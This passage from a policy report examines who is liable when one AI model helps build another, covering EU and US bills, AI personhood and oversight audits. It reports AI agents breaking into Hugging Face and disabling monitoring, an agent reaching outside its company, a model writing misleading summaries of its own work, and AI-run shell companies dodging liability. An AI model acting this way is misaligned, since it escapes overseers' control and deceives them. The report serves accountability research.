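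A fund like this could pay the patient in the data-filter case quickly, without anyone having to find out what model A did. A levy on the use of medical AI products could finance it. The table of injuries would be harder to copy, because a vaccine stays the same for years while developers replace their models every few months. The fund would do little for safety if every developer paid the same levy. Vaccine makers must satisfy a regulator before selling a vaccine, so the vaccine fund does not have to keep vaccines safe. An AI fund would need either a similar check before release or a levy that rose with each developer's record of injuries.

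Money from a fund might also leave the patient's family unsatisfied, since it does nothing about the retribution gap that Danaher described. It could even make matters worse, because no one has a reason to find out what happened when a claim does not depend on fault. A fund could reduce this problem by investigating serious injuries and publishing the results, as accident investigators do after a plane crash. The family would then at least have an explanation, even if no one deserved punishment.

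### The European directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would not have made anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed fault if a company refused. Once a claimant had established fault, courts could also have presumed in some cases that the fault caused what the AI system did. A claimant would still have lost if everyone at the developer had been careful. The Commission planned to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a later review.

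In 2020 the European Parliament had gone further, calling for strict liability and compulsory insurance for those who operate high-risk AI systems, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. A September 2024 study for one of its committees discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability and recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, according to the Parliament's page on the proposal's progress, *AI liability directive*.

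The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the directive. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* gives the official reason as "no foreseeable agreement". In the same article, an aide to Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, argues for keeping the directive. The aide says liability rules add no regulatory burden because they apply only after harm occurs. Companies would probably need insurance, but the Commission estimates that 85% of products and services sold in the EU already have it.

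The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. In a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026, Stanciuc reports, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

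Van Sparrentak's addition matters most for models that build other models, because a company may use such models for months without selling them. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of Parliament see a gap in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies run dangerous experiments. European product liability law does not allow companies such as Hugging Face to sue. The old directive would have allowed it, but a strict rule for testing would also let them sue without having to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory.

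Kokalari's objection about overlap is weaker on compensation than on safety, because fines under the AI Act do not go to the injured. Liability and regulation can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Liability can give a developer a reason to address a new danger that it has discovered in its own models but that regulators may not know about. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may respond better to a direct order than to the threat of a lawsuit.

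### Bills in the United States

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, 2025) would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Liability is strict only for the last, where it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

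Even under strict liability, a patient claiming that a design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Hyperdimensional explains that American law on design defects has moved since 1998 towards this sort of test, which resembles negligence. The patient could argue that the developer should have kept the dosing tables, and the developer would reply that no one could have foreseen that they would be lost. A separate provision may help the patient more, because it would let a court infer a defect if the injury was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. The patient would not then have to explain how model A's filter had changed model B.

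Under the bill, if the developer cannot pay, the company that deployed the model may have to pay instead. This gives victims another possible source of compensation, but it does not give the developer in the judgment-proof example any more reason to buy the precaution. The deployer, such as a software company or hospital, may also have less money than the developer, and the bill does not require anyone to carry insurance.

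A 2026 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn includes similar liability terms. It would also override state frameworks for regulating AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, relies on audits and reporting. Its rules would cover models that developers use only internally, including a model A that never leaves the company. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. These penalties encourage compliance but do not compensate victims. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that states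 could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. Whether states could still pass something like the Future of Life Institute's bill could depend on how courts applied that limit to liability laws.

OpenAI's position has shifted, or at least become less clear. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc. Such a framework would depend on what a model can do, so it would probably exclude a medical product like the one in the data-filter case. It could also place a heavy burden on developers of open models, who cannot control how others use them. Altman has separately warned, as Kahn reports, that powerful open models will bring a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity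 problems.

Only months earlier, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from some lawsuits over mass casualties. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Anthropic backed a competing bill. To gain SB 3444's protection, a developer would need a safety protocol. But PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes an exception for a new model if the developer does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between it and a model already evaluated. A developer that let model A do most of the work on model B might foresee few differences because its staff knew little about how model B was built. Unless courts read "reasonably" as a duty to investigate how a new model differs, developers would benefit from knowing less about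 their models.

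## Holding AI systems themselves to account

Every remedy described so far requires a person or company to pay, explain or change something. Some lawyers and philosophers want to hold the AI system itself partly responsible. They argue that the system made the harmful choice, and that one day there may be no one else to sue.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that an AI system should be responsible for harm may mean any of these things:

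1. It is a moral agent, so it makes sense to blame it.
2. It should be a legal person, able to own property, owe duties and appear in court, because this would solve practical problems.
3. It should be on a register, or have money set aside, so that injured people can find someone to sue and collect what they are owed.

Each claim could be true without the others. A company is a legal person, though few people think it has a mind. A car has a number plate and insurance without being a person of any kind. Slaves under Roman law were plainly moral agents, but *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that they had no legal personhood.

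Most supporters of legal personhood avoid claiming that AI systems can be morally responsible, a claim that Sparrow rejects, as do Porter and colleagues. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant or impose separately. A society could make an AI system punishable, for example, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

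In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) writes that no legal system grants such a status yet and that at least four American states forbid it.

The patient in the data-filter case can sue a developer that is easy to find. A variant of the case tests these proposals where no such company exists. Someone runs a copy of an openly published model on rented servers, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet, tells it to earn money, and dies without leaving a name. The copy, model A, pays its own bills. It retrains another open model on medical text, using the same bad filter, and sells answers from the resulting model, B. A patient with failing kidneys asks model B for a dose, takes it and suffers the same injury.

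In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines a similar agent called Lucy, which controls its own funds and has copied itself to an independent server. Lopez says no one has documented such a system, but that current technology would allow it.

### Iterative liability

The proposal most directly about successors is older than today's models. Eran Kahana introduced "iterative liability" in Stanford Law School's *The Case for Robot Personal Liability* (2011) and restated it in a 2019 post for Stanford Law School. He calls a system that creates others the "parent" and the later versions its "progeny". His rule has these terms:

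- The parent is not liable for its progeny's actions by default, "at least not all of them".
- The rule applies to almost any design that can replicate itself and change from one version to the next.
- Liability moves away from the original developer as the iterations increase, but it does not vanish. The developer it attaches to can be "a human or an AI entity".
- Each new entity is itself subject to the full range of liability standards, beginning with ordinary torts such as negligence. This term comes from the 2011 version.

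Kahana's main reason is that foreseeability fades with each version. He also thinks that making developers liable for the whole chain would discourage innovation. In a postscript he goes further and supports shielding the developers of the most advanced learning systems from responsibility for the harm those systems cause. He does not say how many iterations it takes for foreseeability to fade, which actions remain the parent's responsibility, or how an AI system would pay.

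The rule should make no difference in the data-filter case. The company that made model A also trained, tested and supplied model B, so it is answerable as model B's maker. Allowing an AI system to count as a developer is risky, though. If model A did nearly all the work, the company could argue that model A was model B's real developer, and that liability had moved to a system that owns nothing.

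Suppose a court halved the company's share for each generation built by a model without human involvement, and assigned the rest to the models. For a $1 million injury, the company would pay $500,000 if model B caused it, $250,000 if model C did and $125,000 if model D did. The company could cut its bill by keeping people out of the process. As with tracing, a company can foresee the general danger of leaving its models unchecked, even though Kahana is right that no one can foresee exactly what model D will do.

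Iterative liability is more reasonable for a company that publishes a model which strangers then retrain five times. European law already shifts some liability to another company that substantially modifies a product, but a patient can sue that company. In the ownerless variant, Kahana's rule would probably excuse the publisher of the original model and leave model B liable. The patient could then collect only what was in the wallet, if a court could reach it.

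### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have developed a framework that starts from ownership. As Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, it sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. The framework is based on how medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves.

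| Category | Danger | Accountable owner | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice | The owner |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that prioritises emergency patients | The hospital or manufacturer |
| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Often no one, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
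| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create further agents | Perhaps no one under existing law |

Model A, which cleans up text inside one company, looks low-risk. But it helps to build Model B, which is high-risk because it advises hospitals on doses. Anyone sorting AI systems by risk would therefore have to consider what a system helps to build as well as what it does. Both models have the same owner, however, so under the framework a harmed patient's claim would still be against the developer.

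In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that someone whose agent makes another agent is still responsible for both. He expects this to break down when thousands of layers of agents report to one another and no one can connect cause and effect. He also worries about agents that people start and then forget, which he compares to stray dogs.

However, an AI system can still have an owner even when a long chain hides who it is. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but Lopez points out that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. Under the framework, the agents were therefore pit bulls off the leash rather than wolves.

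AI agents whose owners are hidden need better identification. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises a paper that proposes a "digital collar" showing what an agent can do and who is responsible for it. The Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service, launched in November, is meant to help people verify who is behind an agent, much as the domain name system and security certificates do for websites. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes a register of agents. None of these measures requires treating an AI system as a person.

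The paper by Boddy and others proposes incorporating agents that have no identifiable owner. Such an agent would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, and the paper suggests that some agents would do this voluntarily. In the variant, server companies and payment services would have refused to deal with model A until it put up money, which the patient could have claimed.

This would work only on agents that have no other way to get in. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, and an agent that can do that may also be able to forge a collar. The historical analogy also does little to support the proposal. Farrar notes that medieval England tried to exterminate its wolves, which seems to be more of an argument for shutting such agents down.

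Animal law can also place responsibility on whoever let the animal loose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable for the damage it does. Under that Act, someone who abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person takes over, so a forgotten AI agent would still have a keeper. But an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, in which case its keeper had no reason to think it belonged to a dangerous species. Liability would also be hard to enforce if the keeper had died and could not be identified.

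### Suing the ship

Leibo and colleagues offer a better precedent for the variant. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in another country, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. For a court to find it, the agent would need a stable identity, such as a register entry or a cryptographic address, which they call addressability.

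Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that a lawsuit against a ship does not make the ship a person, just as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) did not make the casks persons. Such a lawsuit lets a court reach owners who are absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. If they are right, a court could seize model A's wallet without declaring model A a person. The ship precedent would then support setting assets aside, but not legal personhood.

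Seizing software would also achieve less than seizing a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one place. A copy of an openly published model is worth almost nothing, and the agent may have other copies elsewhere. The patient's lawyers would instead want to seize the agent's wallet and any prepaid computing time.

Alexander and colleagues also separate two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, which consist of legal relations among people. Persons with legal identity, such as human beings, already exist when the law recognises them. Legal identity brings rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues think the law may eventually have to treat some advanced systems as one kind of person or the other, because treating them as objects would produce contradictory rulings.

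Neither kind suits the variant well. A corporation made up of relations among people is an odd model for an agent with no people behind it. Shruti Rajagopalan similarly argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. Legal identity would give model A rights that do nothing for the patient, and it might even stop a court from ordering the model's deletion.

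### Companies that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most developed argument for acting on AI systems directly. The paper's example is a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees committed murder. The employee knows what they are planning and can prevent the crime by not committing it, while Wal-Mart cannot watch everyone all the time. People who use AI agents are in a similar position to Wal-Mart, because watching every decision would cost more than the agents save.

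Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate. The AI systems would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, whatever those were, so they would try to avoid paying damages and would share control only with systems that had the same goals. The human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

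If model A had run an A-corp and written the filter under contract, the threat of damages might have made it test the filter on dosing tables. But the developer's own liability gives it a reason to train model A to be more careful, and it can change the model's character in a way that an employer cannot change an employee's. The argument for the A-corp is stronger when developers cannot tell what their systems will try to do, which Arbel and colleagues expect to happen often. In the variant, the law would bar model A from operating without a human owner. Arbel and colleagues propose enforcing such rules partly by controlling access to American markets and computing power.

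Delaware is considering something similar. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June, would let AI agents manage "artificial intelligence companies" in a 30-month trial. Each company's sole member would have to be an existing Delaware business, which would have to show that it and the company were adequately capitalised and be able to shut the agent down. The member would not be immune from civil damages for its own acts or omissions in the trial.

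Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal form gives victims a defined party to claim against. That would help in the variant, where there is no other such party, but the bill does not cover agents without owners. In the data-filter case, the patient already has a party to claim against. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill had not reached the legislature by November and that it would exempt many of the companies' records from public disclosure.

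### Empty shells

A company could use an AI system's legal status to avoid paying damages. Suppose the developer moved model A into a separate company with $100,000 in the bank, and that company supplied the filter. If the court held only that company liable for a $5 million injury, the patient would receive almost none of the money.

The patient could still sue the developer for its own carelessness, and California already bars the developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer could try to shift part of the blame to model A, but that is unlikely to work while model A is merely property. If a company stood in model A's place, the developer would have a much better argument, and the patient could lose any part of the company's share of the damages that the company could not pay.

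Requiring each company to hold some capital does not solve the problem. Claudio Zucca points out in an economic analysis, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business that serves 100 hospitals must hold $10 million. If it splits into 100 companies, each serving one hospital and holding $100,000, a patient with a $5 million claim can collect only $100,000 instead of the full amount.

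If all 100 companies use model B, the missing dosing tables can also injure patients at many hospitals at once. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared fault with a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster in any year could fall outside that standard, so no one would have to set money aside for it. Zucca concludes that limited liability for AI companies can work only if courts add together the liabilities of companies under common control, and if developers pay for defects in their models and hold enough capital to do so. Meeting those conditions would come close to holding the developer liable.

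Markovic reports a more aggressive version, described by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business elsewhere. When a regulator pursues one, the others challenge the case in court, take over its assets and create new companies to hold them. Human managers who consider breaking the law risk prison as well as fines, but these companies have no one to imprison. State bans on AI personhood would not stop them, because each would be an ordinary company run by software.

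Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it and answers for what it does. They admit that they do not yet know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. Someone paid to do this would be as convenient to blame as the engineer who signed for the filter.

### Whom a punishment would reach

In Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson discuss an objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. Giving agents capital answers the first part of the objection, since a court can then take the money. It is less clear whether losing the money would change an agent's behaviour. Model A made a mistake rather than weighing the patient's safety against a fine, and the instance that wrote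 the filter had probably stopped running long before the patient was injured.

Arbel and colleagues accept that a sanction does not deter the wrongdoer if it falls on a different AI system. In the data-filter case, there are several candidates:

- the instance of model A that wrote the filter, which no longer exists;
- the other copies of model A, which have the same weights but never saw the task;
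- model B, which learned from the filtered text but had its own training run.

A human offender is still the same person when punished, because one body carries the same memories and character from the crime to the trial. With models, the physical system, memories and character can be separated. If the developer had made model B by training model A further, there would be a stronger case that they were the same system, though perhaps with different goals. Deleting model B might be sensible because it gives dangerous advice, but that would be a product recall rather than a punishment of model A.

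The A-corp avoids part of this puzzle by tying identity to a company instead of a model. Whichever model ran the company would inherit its debts along with its assets, so the patient could collect even after model C had replaced model A. This settles who pays, but it deters harm only if the models running the company expect to keep running it or care what happens to it after they are replaced.

### A credit record for AI systems

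Lopez thinks existing law can deal with agents that belong to someone, and proposes an AI credit system for those that do not. A borrower with a poor credit record pays more or gets no loan, whatever the lender thinks of their character. An AI version would presumably let server companies, payment services and customers refuse an agent that had caused harm, without having to decide whether it was conscious.

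An agent could escape a bad record by copying itself and starting again under a new name. Businesses could respond by treating an agent with no record as a bad risk, or by demanding a deposit, but either measure would also penalize honest new agents. In the variant, a record might have warned patients away from model B after its first few mistakes, but it would not have compensated anyone already injured unless the agent also had to keep money in reserve.

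In the data-filter case, with a record of model A's earlier filters, the engineer could have judged how much checking the new one needed. The developer could keep such a record today without making model A responsible for anything.

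## Records, disclosure and tests of human understanding

With a record of model A's earlier filters, the engineer might have looked more closely at the new one. A fuller record, from the first instruction to the release of model B, would help whoever later had to work out why a patient received an overdose. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that accountability depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, including which model versions, data and approvals were involved.

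The argument is strongest where AI systems do the work. An investigator at an ordinary company can ask the author of a faulty program what they were thinking. But the instance of model A that wrote the filter has stopped running, and another copy could only guess at its reasons. The engineer may have approved hundreds of filters since then and not remember this one.

That claim is too broad, though. A patient in the EU could prove a defect by asking model B the same question again, and under strict liability it doesn't matter who approved what. Records matter most when responsibility depends on what particular people did and knew, as in a negligence claim, a case against directors or any fair judgement of the engineer.

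### What a lineage record would contain

A lineage record would have an entry for every change that went into model B. The entry for the filter might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Filter for the medical text in model B's training data |
| Author | Model A, version 4.1; no human edits |
| Instruction | "Remove low-quality medical text", from the data team |
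| Data source | Medical web pages, 90 million; fingerprint of the files attached |
| Effect | 12 million pages discarded, all kept in storage |
| AI review | Passed; checked the code for errors only |
| Human approval | Engineer's name; read the summary; opened no code and no discarded pages |
| Rule relied on | Engineers may approve from an AI-written summary; name of the manager who signed the rule |
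| Tests of model B | General medical questions; none about kidney disease |
| Signatures | The engineer, the build system and the executive who authorised the release |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Someone with the original pages and the filter could run the filter again, search the discarded pages for the word "kidney" and find the dosing tables in minutes. The record would be useful even though no one noticed the tables when they were discarded. It would be harder to show that the missing tables caused the wrong dose.

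The lines about the engineer matter most for judging blame. Jenkins and colleagues say that a human overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. According to the entry, the engineer could have refused the filter and opened the discarded pages, but the company's procedure did not require it. An investigator would therefore also want to speak to the manager who signed the rule.

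### What existing tools leave out

Developers already keep several kinds of records, none of them designed to show what a model contributed to its successor.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and the leading companies now publish much longer versions called system cards. Model B's card would show how well the model answered medical questions, but the standard headings do not cover who or what prepared the training data.

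An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as datasets, earlier models and software libraries, with their versions and licences. If the developer had made model B by training model A further, model A would be on the list. But model A only wrote a filter, which makes it a tool rather than an ingredient, so the list could be complete without it.

Signed build records show which computer service produced a file, from which source files and when. The cryptographic signature makes later tampering easy to detect. Such a record could prove that the filter the developer ran was the one the engineer approved, but it would not show who wrote the filter or whether anyone had understood it.

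Some coding agents name themselves as co-authors in a line they add when they save a change, and this is the closest thing to a record of AI authorship. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) searched more than 2,000 public AI code repositories for these lines and similar traces, and found them in about 17% of the changes that people and agents proposed between April and June 2026.

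The true share is higher, because some tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program, leave no mark by default. Programmers also often combine many small changes into one before adding them to the shared code, which can erase the marks. A surviving mark shows only that an AI tool took part. It does not include the instruction given to the tool or show whether the person who accepted the change had read it.

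Adding the missing fields would not be technically difficult, at least inside one company, because a developer that runs its own agents can log which version received which instruction. It is harder when one company builds with another's agent because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, someone else may control the logs.

### Records that no one reads and records that models write

A complete record would be too large for anyone to read more than a small fraction of it. Going by figures that Pistillo and colleagues derive from Anthropic's disclosures, agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. This is a good objection to relying on records to prevent harm, since an engineer with two hundred entries to sign would have no more time to look at discarded pages than before, but it is a weaker objection to keeping records for use after an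 accident. Airlines record every flight, even though investigators rarely need the data unless something goes wrong.

More seriously, a model might write the record. If model A filled in the "effect" field, it might repeat its summary and report that the filter had removed badly formatted and duplicate pages. The signatures would then prove that nobody had altered the entry since, but the entry would have been misleading from the start. Jenkins and colleagues add that even in ordinary software, documentation often no longer matches the program it describes.

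The best protection is to measure as much as possible instead of describing it. The system that ran the filter can count the discarded pages and store them, and the approval screen can log whether the engineer opened any. Models would still write some of the text, but an investigator could check it against the files. These checks depend on agents being unable to alter the logs, which a company cannot assume after OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring.

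Keeping everything also conflicts with privacy. The discarded medical pages might include details about real patients, and the hospital's logs certainly would. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, in which each investigator sees only what they are entitled to see, and storing routine data for less time than evidence a regulator may need. Someone still has to decide in advance which data might become evidence, and they could easily mistake a page of dosing numbers for routine data.

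### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 is the first American state law of its kind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea behind it. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which public bodies can then check. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, these developers must:

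- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally;
- publish a transparency report with each new model they release;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

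The transparency report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and summaries of the risk assessments. None of the required items concerns how the developer built the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card containing the required information meets the requirement. The duty to report begins when a developer makes a model available to others, so model A would not need a report if it stayed inside the company.

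The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Wrong medical advice fits none of these categories, so the developer would probably have nothing to report even if the missing tables harmed hundreds of patients one at a time.

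New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk, a law firm, says developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to SB 53. The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might therefore be able to ask about AI authorship without a new law.

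The EU's AI Act requires more detail. Developers of general-purpose models must document the training process, the main design choices, and where the data came from and how they filtered it. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission's template for it covers AI-generated data. High-risk systems, which would probably include the hospital product, need separate technical documentation. According to Jenkins and colleagues, this includes information on the system's design, data governance, human oversight and performance.

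| Document | Who sees it | Would it show that model A helped to build model B? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | No, unless the developer volunteers it |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if the developer treats the practice as a catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 incident report | The same office | No, because the overdose is not a reportable incident |
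| RAISE Act disclosures | New York's regulator and, for some documents, the public | Probably not, unless new rules ask for it |
| AI Act documentation for model B | The AI Office, on request | It should describe the filtering, but need not name the author |
| AI Act summary of training data | The public | Yes if model A had written training text; not if it only removed some |
| AI Act documentation for the hospital product | Authorities | It should mention model B, but probably not model A |

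So no rule in force clearly requires the developer to disclose that a model wrote the filter. Singer and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to address. A week after their report appeared, the state published recommendations for stronger laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these include transparency into automated AI R&D, independent testing throughout training and development, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues write that the recommendations would also make developers report how far they have automated their research. The legislature has not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

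A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct a federal agency to track how AI systems help develop later models. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also let federal evaluators request more information from participating developers. The government would learn about the general trend, but not about any individual filter.

### Why a developer might prefer to keep fewer records

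The lineage record's entry that the engineer opened no discarded pages would be very useful to the patient's lawyers, so the developer's lawyers might advise against recording such things.

Under SB 53, the public cannot use California's public-records law to obtain incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. These protections may encourage frankness, but an injured patient would have to sue to see the most useful evidence. The five-year rule also does not cover the logs behind the documents, so a developer could comply fully and still have no record of what the engineer read.

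Europe's presumption against developers that withhold evidence does not help if the record never existed. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring certain records and telling courts to presume that a missing one would have counted against the developer. If no log showed whether the engineer had opened the discarded pages, the court would assume that the engineer had not. Developers would then gain nothing by failing to keep an embarrassing record.

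Good records can also protect people. An engineer who really read 200 pages would want a log to prove it.

### Apollo's proposed measures

A lineage record covers one change at a time, so it cannot easily show whether a company's checks work in general. Pistillo and colleagues propose a set of measures to assess this. They want a federal task force to turn the measures into a standard. Companies would report the results to the government or in the documents that state laws already require, and outside assessors would check the reports.

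One measure is to hide deliberate faults, such as a change that gives outsiders secret access, among the agents' ordinary work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The United States already uses tests like this in airports and medical laboratories. Airport screeners see fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners already know. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but no one has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

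The share of flaws a company catches depends partly on which work its reviewers see. Suppose monitors flag 80% of the planted flaws, and reviewers who see only the flagged work handle 90% of those flaws correctly. Together they catch 72%. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 80%, because they would never see the rest. A developer could learn more by also giving reviewers work that no monitor had flagged. In the data-filter case, testers could submit a filter that removes dosing tables, with a summary that doesn't mention them, and see how many engineers approve it. They would have to keep the filter out of real training runs. The results might also look too good, since reviewers who suspect a test tend to be more careful.

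Another measure is how long it takes for a monitor to flag an agent's action, for a person to review the flag, and for the company to fix the problem. When an OpenAI agent found a way to reach a chatbot outside the company, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. In an emergency that produced 5,000 flags, review would take 100 weeks at Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 transcripts a week, although a company would presumably move more people to the job. This measure would not have covered the filter, because no monitor flagged it.

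Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies report an automation level for each type of task, on the same scale that Anthropic uses, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with four tasks each, and AI leads 26% of all the tasks. AI might lead about one task in every line, with people still closely involved throughout, or it might lead every task in 26 lines and none in the others. Companies would have to identify the lines in which AI leads every task and state how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking permission.

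Finally, each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally or shutting agents down. It would report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions. Testers would plant bad proposals and count how many the responsible people reject, to check whether people are really deciding. The lists might omit decisions that look minor, such as approving a data filter.

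These figures could change a court's view of the developer, although they would not identify who was responsible for the patient's injury. If a test had shown that engineers approved 60% of planted faulty filters, the managers could hardly claim that the next such approval was unforeseeable. Companies therefore have a reason to resist the test or make it easy to pass.

### Comprehension audits

A company could fill in every line of a lineage record even if no one there understood the filter. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, with something like a doctoral oral exam.

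Independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a contribution, meaning a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs. It may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study it without telling the team, then at short notice summon the people who directed the work and accepted the results, and question them for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use software to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. The questioning tests whether they understood the work when they approved it, so last-minute study should not help.

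The team is jointly responsible, and for each important aspect at least one member must be able to explain it. How well that person must understand it depends on the subject. The questions in the table apply the three tiers to the data-filter case.

| Tier | What it covers | A question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | Which pages does the rule about numbers remove? |
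| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | What did the tests of the filter show, and what did they leave out? |
| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour | Why would model B answer differently after training on the filtered pages? (The team need not know.) |

The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, and an executive becomes responsible for fixing the problems. The pause continues until auditors verify the improvement, even if the team appeals to a review board. A team that doesn't attend the audit in time faces the same restrictions until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly, or on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw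 affected releases and add safeguards. Failures across the company would require changes to its whole safety framework.

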